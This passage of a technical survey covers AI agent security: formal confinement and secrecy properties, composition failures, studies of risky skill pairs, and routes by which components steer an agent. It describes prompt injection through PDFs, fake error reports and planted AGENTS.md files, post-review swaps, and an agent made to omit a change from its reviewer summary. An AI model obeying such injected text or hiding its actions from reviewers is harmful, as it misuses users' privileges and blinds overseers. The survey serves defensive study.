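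Coq has checked all the main steps of that proof, but not yet their combination into one theorem, and one assumption has only been tested. The proof also stops at a version of assembly language in which components are assumed to be isolated. Thibault and colleagues wrote a prototype that enforces the isolation with special hardware, but they haven't verified it.

The converter is in much the same position as the parser. Until it opens a malicious PDF, a reviewer can rely on what its source code does. After that, the attacker has the converter's privileges and any data still in its memory, such as the contracts it converted that morning, so starting a fresh copy for each file is safer. If the converter was malicious from the beginning, there is no period when it can be trusted, and the limit on its privileges is the only protection.

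### P2, P3 and P4

P2 is the property that private file contents never reach outsiders. A converter that receives only public brochures has no secrets to leak, but the user's converter reads private contracts and can hide information in its output even without a network connection. For example, it could write a date as "3 May" or "May 3" depending on whether the contract is worth more than a million dollars. If that date appears in a mail to an outsider, the recipient may learn the answer without the user who approved the mail noticing anything. To guarantee P2 for every converter, trusted code has to keep everything that depends on the converter's output out of mails to outsiders.

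The time a mail leaves can also carry information. Suppose the converter waits between 0 and 59 seconds before it returns, and the loop then sends an outsider a mail with fixed text. If the outsider can work out the delay to the second, each mail reveals $\log_2 60 \approx 5.9$ bits. A random password of eight lower-case letters contains about 37.6 bits, so seven mails can transmit it.

*Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* suggests that when attackers can observe timing, the best one can hope for in practice may be a weaker form of noninterference, which compares only runs that finish. Garby and colleagues prove a probabilistic version of this property for agents.

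P3, that every request gets an answer, can't be guaranteed if the answer depends on the converter, because $C$ may run forever. The verified web server avoids this problem only because F\* rejects any handler it can't prove will finish. For other systems, *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* suggests time-outs that force the surrounding code to return control.

With a time-out, an operator can prove the weaker property that every request gets either an answer or a failure report within $T$ seconds. Suppose a failure report takes at most $\delta$ seconds to send. The loop starts a timer when the request arrives, and if it hasn't sent an answer after $T - \delta$ seconds, it stops waiting and sends the report. This works with any converter that can't stop the timer or use up the memory and processor time that the loop needs. But if the converter always hangs, the user will get only failure reports.

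Compilation can also destroy P3 while preserving P1. Abate and colleagues describe a source language that stops every program after a set number of events, and a compiler that removes the limit. Any finite attack fits within some limit, so robust safety properties survive. But compilation breaks the property that every run ends, which held for the source programs.

P4 requires the converted text to be faithful to the PDF. A converter that returns "The fee is \$0" for every file violates P4, and confinement can't prevent this because the converter has to be allowed to return text. Correctness can be robust when trusted code does the work itself. In Patrignani and Garg's example, a program that computes Fibonacci numbers gives correct results as long as hostile code can't tamper with its intermediate values. The mail agent leaves the whole conversion to the untrusted component, so trusted code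 has to check the result.

Andrici, Pribisova and colleagues (2026), in *Misquoted No More*, verify a wrapper around an AI agent. The wrapper reads a file, lets the agent work on it, and reads it again. It then passes the old contents, the task and the new contents to a function called *validate*, which checks the new contents. They prove that the wrapper reports success only if the new contents pass this check, for any agent that can be written in a simple language whose programs always finish.

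The theorem doesn't establish whether *validate* is a good check, or limit what the agent did to other files in the meantime. For P4, someone would still have to write a function that recognises a faithful conversion. The paper's mathematical proof shows how well the approach can work when a good check exists. Anthropic's model Claude wrote around 80 of the proof's more than 900 definitions, mostly proofs of statements the researchers had formulated. Readers don't have to trust Claude, because F\* checks the proofs.

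### When the surrounding code includes a language model

All these theorems are about programs that exchange data through an interface. When an ordinary program receives text from the converter, its code determines what happens next, and someone can analyse that code for every possible text. Nobody can do this for a language model, and any text in its context window may change its behaviour. Permission to return text to a model therefore gives the converter much more power than permission to return text to an ordinary program. If the model follows instructions in the text, the converter can indirectly use every tool the model can call.

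The safe way to apply the theorems is to treat the model as part of $C$, along with the converter. The trusted program $P$ then consists only of ordinary code such as the gateway and the timer. The proof of P1 still works because it makes no assumption about the model. P2 becomes much harder to prove because $C$ now includes a component that both reads the private files and writes the mails.

*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) takes this approach and proves a safety theorem for every finite trace that a hostile language model can produce. Before each action, a program called Z3 checks whether the action is consistent with rules that people have written, and the model can't read or alter the checker. The check is sufficient only if the formula Z3 receives specifies every relevant fact. For example, if the formula didn't specify an email's recipient, the check would show only that the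 email might be allowed.

The theorem also assumes that someone can translate natural language into formal actions, which the paper describes as an active research problem. P1 hardly needs this translation because a call to the mail tool is already a formal object, but a rule against sending anything embarrassing would depend heavily on it.

The fixed interfaces in *When Good Components Go Bad* also fit agents poorly. The paper assumes that the components and their privileges are settled before the program starts, and leaves components created during a run to future research. Its theorem therefore doesn't cover an agent that installs a skill halfway through a task. The skill's written instructions don't even have their own interface, because they enter the same context window as the user's request.

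Some requirements for agents can't be expressed as a set of acceptable traces. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, point out that the same action can be legitimate or a violation depending on whose instruction led to it. Suppose a user asks the agent to deal with a contract as it sees fit, and the contract PDF contains a hidden sentence telling the agent to forward it to a particular law firm. If the agent forwards it, the log is the same whether the model was following the user's request or the hidden sentence, so no set of traces can allow one case and forbid the other.

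Siu and colleagues define four properties of this kind, including one that the agent carries out commands only from authenticated sources. They use idealised functions called oracles to decide whether an action violates these properties. P1 doesn't need an oracle, because the user's click is an event in the log. But under P1 any click counts as approval, even if the converter's text misled the user about what the mail contains.

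## Can components that are each safe form an unsafe system?

The mail agent may be unsafe even if every component has been checked and found harmless, depending on what the checks established. The gateway's proof of P1 covers every possible converter and every combination of untrusted components, so installing more of them can't invalidate it. Checking that each component is harmless on its own doesn't guarantee that they are safe together. For P2, which keeps private file contents from outsiders, even a proof that covers every input a component could receive may not be enough.

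### Two secure programs that leak a secret together

In this example, two small programs help the mail agent write to outsiders. The *greeter* picks "Hi" or "Hello" with equal probability to open a mail, sends its choice to the *adviser*, waits for the reply "keep" or "switch", and sends the mail with the resulting greeting. The adviser can read the user's private contract but can't send anything outside the system.

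Each program would pass a separate security review. The adviser cannot reach an outsider. The only private information the greeter receives is the adviser's reply, and whatever that reply is, the greeter is equally likely to output "Hi" or "Hello", so an outsider who reads the greeting learns nothing about the reply.

But the adviser has the result of the toss before it replies, and its code could follow this table:

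| Contract over \$1 million? | Coin toss | Adviser's reply | Mail begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Hi | keep | Hi |
| No | Hello | switch | Hi |
| Yes | Hi | switch | Hello |
| Yes | Hello | keep | Hello |

Write the toss $r$, the reply $y$, the secret $s$ and the greeting $g$ as 0 or 1, and let $\oplus$ be addition with $1 \oplus 1 = 0$. Then

$$g = r \oplus y = r \oplus (r \oplus s) = s$$

The greeting equals the secret in every run. The greeter's review allowed for all four combinations of toss and reply, but with this adviser and a small contract, only two can occur, and both produce "Hi".

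This is why the assume-guarantee rules for safety properties can't be used to defend P2. They apply to properties that can be checked one run at a time, where removing possible runs can't create a violation. Secrecy depends on which other runs were possible. *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) illustrates this with a system that allows every conceivable run. The system is secure because any public behaviour can accompany any private behaviour. If all runs are removed except those in which the system repeats its private inputs on a public channel, it leaks all of those inputs, even though every remaining run was possible before. Connecting a component to others also removes runs, as the adviser removed some of the greeter's.

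Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so agents contain many steps that resemble the greeter's coin toss.

### Which connections keep secrets safe

McCullough showed in 1988 that secure systems can become insecure when connected. He defined security as generalized noninterference, which extends noninterference to systems that make random choices. In McLean's version, a system is secure if, for any two possible runs, there is a possible run with the private inputs of the first and the public inputs and outputs of the second. The private outputs of this third run can differ from those of the other two. The greeter has this property because, for any reply and any greeting, some toss is consistent with both.

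The greeter fails McCullough's own version, which is stricter. Under that version, a change in a private input can't alter earlier private outputs, but the greeter outputs the toss before it gets the reply. McLean says this difference doesn't affect the results about composition.

McLean compares several secrecy properties under different kinds of connection. In a cascade, one system passes its output to the next and gets nothing back. With feedback, the second system's output returns to the first. The table shows what happens when both systems have the same property:

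| Property | Requirement | Cascade | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | any possible private activity can accompany any possible public activity | holds | holds |
| Noninference | deleting all private activity from a possible run leaves a possible run | holds | holds |
| Generalized noninterference | the private inputs of any possible run can accompany the public activity of any other, with private outputs free to change | holds | may fail |

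In a cascade, the adviser would have to reply without knowing the result of the toss, so the greeting would still reveal nothing. With feedback, the adviser learns the result before replying. McLean advises designers to avoid feedback whenever possible, but an agent can't avoid it because every tool result returns to the model that chooses the next tool call.

The properties that still hold under feedback have drawbacks. The greeter doesn't satisfy separability, because the toss and the reply together determine the greeting. But separability also forbids public events from affecting private ones, so a system couldn't record outsiders' requests in an audit file and send that file over a private channel. Noninference is too weak in general, because it allows added private inputs to influence what outsiders see.

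McCullough's solution was a property called restrictiveness, which still holds after components are connected in any of these ways. Roughly, it requires that a private input never change which public behaviour is possible from then on, given everything that has already happened. The greeter fails this test because, once the coin has landed, the reply determines the greeting. McLean considers separability a simpler alternative.

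Tools that programmers use to check for leaks, such as Jif and JSFlow, enforce another condition, which forbids secrets from changing what a program outputs to outsiders but lets them affect whether the program reaches that output. This makes loops much easier to handle. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld proved in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* that two programs that each satisfy this condition can violate it when they run in parallel.

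For example, one scheduling program emails an outsider "Thursday suits me", but hangs if the contract is worth more than a million dollars. Another emails "Friday suits me", but hangs if the contract is worth less. On its own, each program sends either a fixed sentence or nothing, which the condition permits. If both programs run, the outsider gets exactly one email, and the day in it reveals whether the contract is worth more or less than a million dollars.

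The result depends on fair scheduling, meaning that neither program can wait forever for its turn. Under an unfair scheduler, both programs might send nothing, whatever the secret is, so neither mail is guaranteed to appear.

Rafnsson and Sabelfeld also study a stricter condition that forbids leaks through hanging. The condition still holds when programs that meet it run in parallel, whether or not scheduling is fair. It can fail if a program's output immediately becomes its own input, so they build larger systems from connections that rule this out. The secrecy theorem that Garby and colleagues proved for agents doesn't cover leaks through whether a program finishes, so an operator who runs two such agents on the same private files should not assume the theorem covers the pair.

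### Capabilities that are dangerous only together

Most combinations that worry people who install skills are much more obvious than the greeter and the adviser. For example, an agent with one skill that reads private files and another that sends mail can mail the files to a stranger. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026) analyses such cases with a framework from another paper of the same month.

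The framework treats each capability as a point in a set $V$. A rule has the form $S \to v$, and it adds capability $v$ once the system has every capability in $S$. To find out what a starting set $A$ can lead to, you apply the rules until nothing new appears:

$$C_0 = A, \qquad C_{i+1} = C_i \cup \{v : (S \to v) \text{ is a rule and } S \subseteq C_i\}$$

The final set is the closure of $A$, written $\text{cl}(A)$. If $F$ is the set of forbidden capabilities, then $A$ is safe when $\text{cl}(A)$ contains nothing from $F$. Spera proves with three points that two safe sets can have an unsafe union:

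1. Let $u_1$ be "can read private files", $u_2$ "can send mail to outsiders", and $f$ "can send private files to outsiders". Only $f$ is forbidden.
2. The only rule is $\{u_1, u_2\} \to f$.
3. The set $\{u_1\}$ is safe, because the rule also needs $u_2$, so $\text{cl}(\{u_1\}) = \{u_1\}$.
4. The set $\{u_2\}$ is safe for the same reason.
5. The union $\{u_1, u_2\}$ triggers the rule, and its closure contains $f$.

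Two safe sets of capabilities can't form an unsafe union if every rule needs only one input. Anything the union leads to must then follow from a capability in one of the sets, so if the union is unsafe, one of the sets was already unsafe.

The proof is correct, and it doesn't contradict the earlier result that safety properties compose. Each skill's safety claim depends on an unstated assumption that the other skill breaks. The file reader is safe only if no other component can send mail, and the mail sender is safe only if no other component supplies private files.

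Spera presents this as the first formal proof that safety fails to compose when capabilities depend on each other jointly. That may be true for joint dependencies, but McCullough proved almost forty years earlier that secure systems can form an insecure one, and did so for a property where the failure is harder to foresee. In logical terms, Spera proves that "$p$ and $q$ together imply $f$" can hold when neither $p$ nor $q$ implies $f$ alone. Spera acknowledges that the link between such dependencies and if-then statements in logic is long established.

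The framework is more useful for calculation. A computer can find the closure in time proportional to the size of the rule set by tracking how many inputs each rule still lacks. Any subset of a safe set is safe, so the unsafe combinations are those that contain a minimal unsafe set, meaning an unsafe set that becomes safe if you remove any member. Spera also shows how to update the results when a rule changes, without starting again, using methods from database research.

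Rules with several inputs are common in practice. Spera examined 900 recorded runs of tool-using agents from two public benchmarks and found at least one such rule in 42.6% of them. These rules described ordinary dependencies, such as a tool that needs the results of two others, so the figure doesn't measure how often combinations are dangerous.

### Errors in the framework's other theorems

Some of Spera's further results are wrong, and the three-point example is enough to refute two of them.

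According to one theorem, gains in capability are submodular, meaning that a new capability adds less the more the system already has. Starting from an empty system, $u_1$ and $u_2$ each give a closure of size 1 on their own, but together they give a closure of size 3. Adding $u_2$ therefore brings one new capability to an empty system and two to a system that already has $u_1$, so the gain grows instead of shrinking.

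This also removes the basis for a guarantee that a greedy search, which always takes the capability with the largest immediate gain, achieves at least 63% of the best possible total. Suppose two capabilities unlock ten others, but only when combined, while two other capabilities each unlock one on their own. A greedy search that may choose two capabilities picks the second pair and ends up with 4 capabilities in total, while the best choice gives 12.

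Spera also claims that every safe addition to a system supplies the last missing input of some rule. This is false in the three-point example, where an empty system can safely add $u_1$ but the only rule still needs $u_2$. Spera's proof that the method lists every safe way to extend a system relies on this claim, so the proof fails too. If the list is short enough, the method can omit either $u_1$ or $u_2$.

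There is also an error about difficulty. Spera claims that deciding whether a set $B$ is a minimal unsafe set is coNP-complete, a class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method, and repeats this in *Capability Safety as Datalog*. But a fast method follows directly from the definition:

1. Compute $\text{cl}(B)$ and check that it contains something forbidden.
2. For each member $b$ of $B$, compute $\text{cl}(B \setminus \{b\})$ and check that it contains nothing forbidden.

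Checking whether a set with $n$ members is a minimal unsafe set takes $n+1$ closure computations, each of them fast. The problem could therefore be coNP-complete only if P = NP, which almost all computer scientists doubt. But listing all the minimal unsafe sets can be slow, because there may be very many. If a forbidden outcome needs one capability from each of 20 pairs, there are at least $2^{20}$ minimal unsafe sets, about a million.

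None of these errors affects the theorem that two safe sets can have an unsafe union. The method's practical limitation is that someone has to list a new skill's capabilities, and the rules that involve them, before an operator can apply it. For an unverified skill, nobody has established that list. If the list omits a capability, the calculation can classify a dangerous combination as safe. An operator can avoid this by assuming that the skill has every capability the system doesn't block, but then much of the safety argument depends on that blocking.

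### How many marketplace skills are dangerous together

The number of possible skill combinations is enormous. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the index SkillsMP listed over 1.9 million public skill files collected from GitHub. ClawHub, a marketplace that reviews submissions, had over 65,000 skills, which alone form about 2.1 billion pairs.

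In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) downloaded 1,520 skills from ClawHub to estimate how many pairs are risky. A program searched each skill's instructions and code for signs of eight capabilities, such as reading files, using passwords or sending data over the network. The researchers then defined ten forbidden combinations, such as reading files and sending data, which together make it possible to steal files.

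By this standard, 869 of the skills contained a forbidden combination on their own. The remaining 651 form 211,575 pairs, and 22.25% of these pairs have a forbidden combination that neither skill has alone. Many of the matches were false alarms, because the program searched for words and code patterns and could flag a phrase like "no API keys needed".

Wang and colleagues therefore drew a sample of 200 matches, which two language models assessed before a person made the final decision. After weighting the results by how common each combination was, they estimated that 18.2% of the matches were real risks, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.3% to 27.4%. If matches for the same pair tend to be right or wrong together, about 4% of all pairs are risky. Ten skills picked at random from the 651 would form 45 pairs, of which about two, on average, would be risky.

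The estimate depends on a single reviewer who could see the models' verdicts before deciding. It also counts pairs that have what an attack requires, even if no agent would ever combine them.

Li and colleagues searched for pairs and longer chains that agents do combine. Their program, KnotScryer, examined 13,598 skills that ClawHub had marked as clean after its own security checks. It works in four steps:

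1. Summarise what each skill takes in, what it produces and what side effects it has.
2. Link an output of one skill to an input of another if the types of data match, the agent can see the output, the agent can supply the input, and the skills' files contain evidence for this.
3. Search for paths along which private data or untrusted text reaches a forbidden operation, such as sending data out or running code, without a safeguard on the way.
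4. Trace a marker along each path to check that the data gets through, and ask a language model whether a plausible task could lead an agent to use the skills in that order.

KnotScryer found 612 such chains. Li and colleagues then attacked all of them on an isolated network. The attacker couldn't change any skill or the user's request, but could plant text where a skill would read it, for instance in a public comment or an incoming email. They tried three agent frameworks with three models each, and counted an attack as successful if it worked within two attempts.

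Across the nine combinations, an average of 79.2% of the chains were exploitable. The rates ranged from 51.1% for GPT-5.5 in the framework OpenClaw to 96.9% for the same model in OpenCode. Li and colleagues attribute OpenClaw's lower average partly to a gateway that some of its skill calls pass through. Other factors must also matter, because with Claude Sonnet 4.6 a far higher share of chains was exploitable in OpenClaw (92.3%) than in the other two frameworks (65.0% and 68.0%).

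They also compared the 612 chains with results from a Cisco scanner that examines one skill at a time. In 84 chains, or 13.7%, the scanner had labelled every skill safe, so a user who relied on both ClawHub and Cisco would have had no warning about them. The scanner had flagged at least one skill in another 522 chains, and the labels for the remaining six were incomplete. The 13.7% is the share of detected chains that the second scanner also missed completely, not the success rate of attacks or the share of skill combinations that are dangerous.

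One of their test cases closely resembles the mail agent. The user has one skill that reads mail and another that sends it, and asks the agent to check the inbox and deal with whatever needs attention. An attacker who knows which skills the user has installed sends an email asking for financial information from other messages. The agent sends the attacker contract amounts and supplier names. When Li and colleagues removed the sending skill, the attack failed. A gateway that enforced P1 would have held the outgoing mail until the user approved it.

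KnotScryer probably misses most of the dangerous chains. On a subset of 1,062 popular skills, it found 13 chains, while a cruder method that only matches risk labels produced 829,462 candidates. Li and colleagues tested a random sample of 500 of those candidates on the three frameworks with GLM-5.1, and 16.5% of the attacks succeeded. If the sample is representative, about 137,000 of the candidates would succeed against each framework on average.

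Without the requirement that the agent can see a skill's output, KnotScryer found 126 chains on the same subset, and 40% of the attacks on them succeeded. That is about 50 exploitable chains per framework, compared with the original 13. Li and colleagues don't claim to have found every chain, so 612 is best read as a minimum.

### Does the agent use the combination?

A dangerous pair of skills does harm only if the model uses them together. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) measures this with SCR-Bench, a set of tests in a simulated environment. The agent fails a test only if it causes a harmful change in that environment, not if it only describes one.

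In 150 of the cases, one skill finds a target, such as a device or a setting, and another can act on it. With no skills, or only the one that finds targets, none of the nine models caused harm. With only the skill that acts, the average rate of harm was 1.4%. With both skills and a neutrally worded request, it was 33.6%.

A simple formula separates the effect of the combination from the effects of the parts. If $R_{AB}$ is the rate of harm with both skills, $R_A$ and $R_B$ the rates with one, and $R_0$ the rate with neither, the interaction is

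$$R_{AB} - R_A - R_B + R_0 = 33.6 - 0 - 1.4 + 0 = 32.2 \text{ percentage points}$$

Nearly all the harm therefore comes from the combination. This is partly due to the test's design. A case counts as harmful only if the agent acts on the same target that the other skill found, so one skill alone had little chance of meeting that condition.

The models behind this average also differed widely. With both skills and the neutral request, DeepSeek-V4 caused harm in 91.5% of trials, GPT-5.5 in 48.1%, GPT-5.4 in 4.4%, and Claude Opus 4.5 in none. Claude Opus 4.6 caused harm in 1.3% of trials, no more than with the acting skill alone.

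A model that resists one kind of combination may fail against another. In a second group of tests, Xie and colleagues let models install something harmful, either directly or after a review skill had endorsed it. Across five models, the average installation rate rose from 1.1% without the endorsement to 83.9% with it. Claude Opus 4.5, which had done no harm when given both skills and a neutral request, installed the harmful item in all 401 trials after an endorsement. These tests show that a mistaken review can lead a model to install something it would otherwise usually reject, but they don't show that harmless parts alone can cause harm, since the item was harmful from the start.

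In the remaining tests, ten models had to approve or reject risky requests in areas such as finance and privacy. They approved 15.7% of the requests when the accompanying text was unrelated, 27.0% when it described a related task, and 34.0% when another skill had supplied a favourable but non-binding assessment. The increase from 15.7% to 27.0% didn't involve a second skill, so only part of the total effect comes from combining skills. Kimi-K2's approval rate rose from 47.3% to 88.4%, while GPT-5.4's fell slightly.

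Wang and colleagues found more direct evidence that a model's tendency to comply or refuse matters. They gave models pairs of skills that together make it possible to download a program from the internet and run it, then asked the models to do both. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued both commands in all nine trials, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in all nine, and Claude Opus 4.7 usually issued the download command but never ran the program.

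Wang and colleagues then tested six other models, keeping the request the same and changing only the installed skills. The models agreed to the request in 17 of 18 trials with no skills installed, in 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair, and in 11 of 18 with the dangerous pair. So the dangerous pair didn't make the models more likely to agree. Because the models had no tools and the researchers judged only their written answers, the experiment can't show what a dangerous pair adds to an agent's abilities.

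Combining skills may add no new capabilities to an agent that already has broad permissions. An agent that can run any command on the user's computer can usually read files, open network connections and start programs before it loads any skills. In Spera's terms, the forbidden capability is already in the closure. The mail-reading case was different because the agent needed the second skill to send anything.

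An agent can also become unsafe when it has access to private data, reads text from strangers and can send messages out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". *Unsafe Only in Combination* (2026) tests the three capabilities separately and together using CCL-Bench, a benchmark adapted from existing tests of agent security. The paper estimates how much the risk of the full combination exceeds the risk expected from its parts.

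The same work introduces a defence that stores dangerous combinations as rules with several inputs, much like Spera's, and gives each rule a weight. When a tool call would complete such a combination, the defence searches for the smallest change that makes the call safe. Across three sets of tests, it reduced the attack success rate from 27.03% to 1.18%.

### Checking a combination before installation

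Wang and colleagues propose a check that runs whenever a user installs a skill. It merges the new skill's capabilities with those already present and determines whether the addition completes any of ten forbidden combinations. The most serious combinations block the installation, and the others produce a warning. The check takes less than a millisecond, but it detects only those ten combinations, and only if the capability labels are correct.

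Blocking every such combination would soon make the agent hard to use. According to the labels, 45.6% of the 1,520 skills can read files and 70.5% can send data over the network. The chance that five skills picked at random lack at least one of these capabilities is at most

$$0.544^5 + 0.295^5 \approx 0.05$$

At least 95% of such users would therefore have everything needed to send private files to a stranger. For this reason, Wang and colleagues also suggest controls that act while the agent is running. The agent could ask the user before passing data from a file-reading skill to an unrelated skill with network access. Alternatively, the system could attach permissions to the data, which each subsequent skill could reduce but not expand.

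## By what routes does one component come to steer the rest of an agent?

A single component can endanger an agent without any dangerous partner if it gets the rest of the system to work for it. The PDF converter could do this in five ways, and each breaks an assumption that an operator might rely on:

| Route | What the converter does | Assumption it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Text | returns text that the model obeys | only the user and the developer give the agent instructions |
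| Inherited authority | runs code with the user's privileges | a component does only what its job requires |
| Persistence | changes files that later sessions load | removing a component ends its influence |
| Lasting approval | changes after the user has approved it | the version that runs is the version the user approved |
| Position | supplies false information | the user and the agent decide on accurate information |

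### Text that the model obeys

Database programmers can reliably keep data from being run as commands by using parameterised queries, which send the command separately from the values that users type. If a customer enters a database command as their name, the database treats it as text. In *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, Li and colleagues point out that skills have no such separation. A skill's instructions and the documents it reads are all ordinary language, and the model processes them in the same way.

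A skill's one-line description enters the context window at startup, so instructions hidden there can affect the agent even if it never uses the skill. This makes the description more important to review than the skill's long instructions. The model also chooses skills by their descriptions, so an author can attract more requests to a skill by writing a description that fits as many requests as possible.

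One partial defence is to have models rank instructions by source, so that a developer's instructions outrank text from a web page. This can help against a malicious PDF but not against a malicious skill, because the defence ranks the skill's instructions as trusted.

### Why the model is a confused deputy

Malicious text can act only through the tools the model can call. A model that obeys such text is what computer scientists call a confused deputy, a program misled into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. For example, a caretaker with a master key might find a note asking for the plumber to be let into flat 4, and open the door. The lock worked properly, and the note's author had no key. But the caretaker is allowed to open flat 4 only when the tenant asks, and the tenant didn't write the note.

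The model is in the caretaker's position because it can use the user's files and accounts, which the author of a malicious text can't reach. A tool call also contains only a tool's name and its arguments, with no record of whose words prompted it. A program that checks permissions therefore sees an ordinary request from the user's agent. (Labelling data by origin is one way to add the missing record.)

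In June 2026, the security firm Tenet demonstrated an attack that used a fake error report to steer a coding agent. Developers use Sentry to collect error reports from their apps, and an attacker can submit a fake one without a stolen password or access to the company's network. According to Hackread's *Agentjacking*, Tenet hid instructions in a fake report. When a developer asked a coding agent to investigate the error, the agent could read the report through an MCP server and follow the instructions. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the attack could make agents run arbitrary code. The MCP server only had to pass on the report it received, so proving that the server worked correctly wouldn't have prevented the attack.

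*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes, as Siu and colleagues do, that agents act only on authenticated instructions. Users can delegate authority, for example by telling the agent to follow a recipe. Installing a skill also delegates authority, but the skill format doesn't require anyone to define how far that authority extends.

An operator can solve the problem for a particular action by removing the model's authority to take it. The gateway that enforces P1 does this for outside mail.

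### Code that runs with the user's authority

A component that includes a script may not need to mislead the model at all. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of actions available to the agent and $\mathcal{D}$ the set of actions a skill declares. Li and colleagues observe that the skill format leaves

$$\mathcal{A} \setminus \mathcal{D}$$

open to every installed skill. The converter might declare only that it reads PDFs and returns text, while $\mathcal{A}$ includes opening network connections and reading saved passwords. Many programs also keep their access keys in environment variables, settings that a script can read without opening any file, so this kind of theft leaves no trace in a record of file access.

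In December 2025, researchers at Cato CTRL demonstrated the problem using a skill advertised as a GIF converter. Its script downloaded and ran ransomware, which encrypted the user's files, while the model received a normal-looking result. A more careful model could not have spotted the attack by reading the script, because the code never entered the context window.

What a script can reach depends on the program that runs it. The same skill runs in an isolated environment on Anthropic's Claude API but has the user's full privileges under Claude Code, unless the user turns on Claude Code's isolation modes. Skill authors can list the tools a skill may use. Claude Code applies that list when it authorises tool calls, but Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, doesn't read it. A reviewer who tests a skill in Claude Code may therefore see a restriction that doesn't apply when a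 company runs the skill in an agent built with the SDK.

### Files that later sessions load

Coding agents usually read a file of standing instructions when they start, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Any component that can write to the user's files can add a line to this file, and the agent can't tell that line from one the user wrote. The line then affects even sessions that never use the component, and it remains after the user deletes the component. Stored memory carries the same risk. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) includes poisoned memory among four attacks on agents that research teams demonstrated within ten days in July 2026.

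Attackers can also plant a complete instruction file. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* (October 2026) describes an AGENTS.md file, disguised as engineering notes, that the company found in a customer's Downloads folder. A coding agent running in that folder followed the file and tried to install a known malicious package, but Forever's software stopped the installation before any code ran. The file told the agent to rewrite its own configuration, which could then let the attacker run malware or obtain the agent's login token.

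According to Forever, a website can save a file to Downloads without a click and choose its name and contents. Operating systems block downloaded programs until the user approves them, but a text file doesn't trigger that check. Forever reproduced the attack on Codex and Claude Code, using the attacker's original file in an isolated virtual machine for the Codex test. These tests show that a website could deliver such a file, but nobody knows how the customer's file arrived.

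It is also unclear how many people are exposed. Forever reports in one place that about half of its customers run a coding agent inside Downloads, but elsewhere it uses that figure for companies whose employees use coding agents at all.

An agent program can ask the user before it accepts instructions or settings from a new file. Forever's argument that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because agents are meant to follow the AGENTS.md file in their folder, is therefore too strong. Anthropic has already fixed two related flaws in Claude Code that Check Point Research disclosed in February 2026. One let a downloaded project run commands before the user had agreed to trust it. The other let a project's settings send the agent's traffic, including login tokens, to an attacker's server.

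Settings files were a risk for ordinary code editors too. Google Cloud describes one in a folder labelled as a coding challenge that caused the editor to download and run malicious code when someone opened the folder. Security engines failed to detect it for several days.

### Approval that outlives the thing approved

When a user installs a skill, a single approval covers everything the skill later directs the agent to do, in every session. Updated versions inherit that approval.

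A skill's behaviour can change even if its files stay the same, when it depends on something outside its folder. For example, a script may name a software package without specifying a version, so the computer installs whichever version is current. In January 2026, the security company SafeDep showed how an attacker could wait until a skill had passed review before publishing a malicious version of the package, so that no malicious code would exist during the review.

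The instructions can also come from outside the component. In June 2026, researchers at Air Security distributed a skill that referred agents to a documentation page they controlled. The page delivered harmful instructions only after the skill had passed review and gained users, and the researchers took control of more than 26,000 agents. The same group found that 17,822 of 142,836 published skills, about one in eight, refer to external instructions that could change in this way.

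Li and colleagues suggest tying each approval to a cryptographic fingerprint of the skill's files, so any change would require a new approval. This would stop silent updates to the skill, but users would also have to approve every legitimate update. It wouldn't have stopped Air Security's attack, because the skill's own files never changed.

A skill is difficult to withdraw because the format has no way to disable the copies on users' machines, even after a marketplace removes the skill from its listings.

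### False information from a trusted position

Suppose a contract sets a fee of \$50,000 and the converter returns "\$5,000". The converter hasn't changed since the user approved it, it has used no extra privileges, and the text it returns contains no instructions. The model summarises that text correctly, and the user approves an email with the wrong figure. P1 therefore holds, but P4 fails. This time the user is in the caretaker's position, because they have real authority and were given a false reason to use it.

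A component can also influence a decision without false facts or explicit instructions. Qu and colleagues give the example of an agent that reviews scientific papers and reads, in the paper itself, that leading experts consider it the best work in the field. They require that such additions make no difference:

$$J(q, d \oplus \delta) = J(q, d)$$

Here $q$ is the user's request, $d$ is the data the agent has to read, and $J$ is the agent's decision. The symbol $\delta$ is any added content that leaves the correct answer unchanged, such as self-praise in a paper.

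This condition doesn't help with the altered fee, because even a perfect reasoner who saw only the converter's text would get the fee wrong. Qu and colleagues separately require components to keep to their documented behaviour, though they explain this mainly in terms of hidden side effects, such as reading unrelated files. An agent that rejected every paper would also satisfy the equation, so the condition rules out this kind of manipulation but not bad judgment.

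The risk is greater when a component supplies evidence about another component or about itself. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, the review skill's endorsement led models to install a harmful item. In February 2026, Mitiga Labs published a skill that sent out a project's entire codebase and left the audit log empty, so a user who relied on the log would have found nothing wrong.

An attacker whose instructions persist can also control the evidence reviewers see. A daily.dev summary of NVIDIA research describes a compromised software library that writes an AGENTS.md file, which makes Codex alter a program and omit the change from its summary for reviewers. OpenAI concluded that the attack was not significantly riskier than any compromised library. That is reasonable with respect to privileges, since the library's code already runs on the user's machine, but reviewers who trust the agent's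 summary are less likely to discover the change.

### Which boundaries each extension format defines

Li and colleagues compare skills with MCP and with ChatGPT plugins, an older format. A plugin was a web service that ChatGPT could call. Its author had to list the permitted operations and the type of each argument, and the code ran on the provider's servers.

| Boundary | ChatGPT plugins (2023–2024) | MCP (from 2024) | Agent Skills (from 2025) |
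|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the component's specification | typed operations | typed operations | free text, often with scripts |
| Separation of instructions from data | part of the design | partial, depends on the client program | none |
| Declaration of what the component may do | binding | depends on the client program | optional, with no duty to enforce it |
| Limits on what the user's consent covers | the listed operations, in one conversation | none that the format enforces | none: one approval covers all actions and later sessions |
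| Where the code runs | on the provider's servers | may be the user's machine | depends on the program, may be the user's machine |
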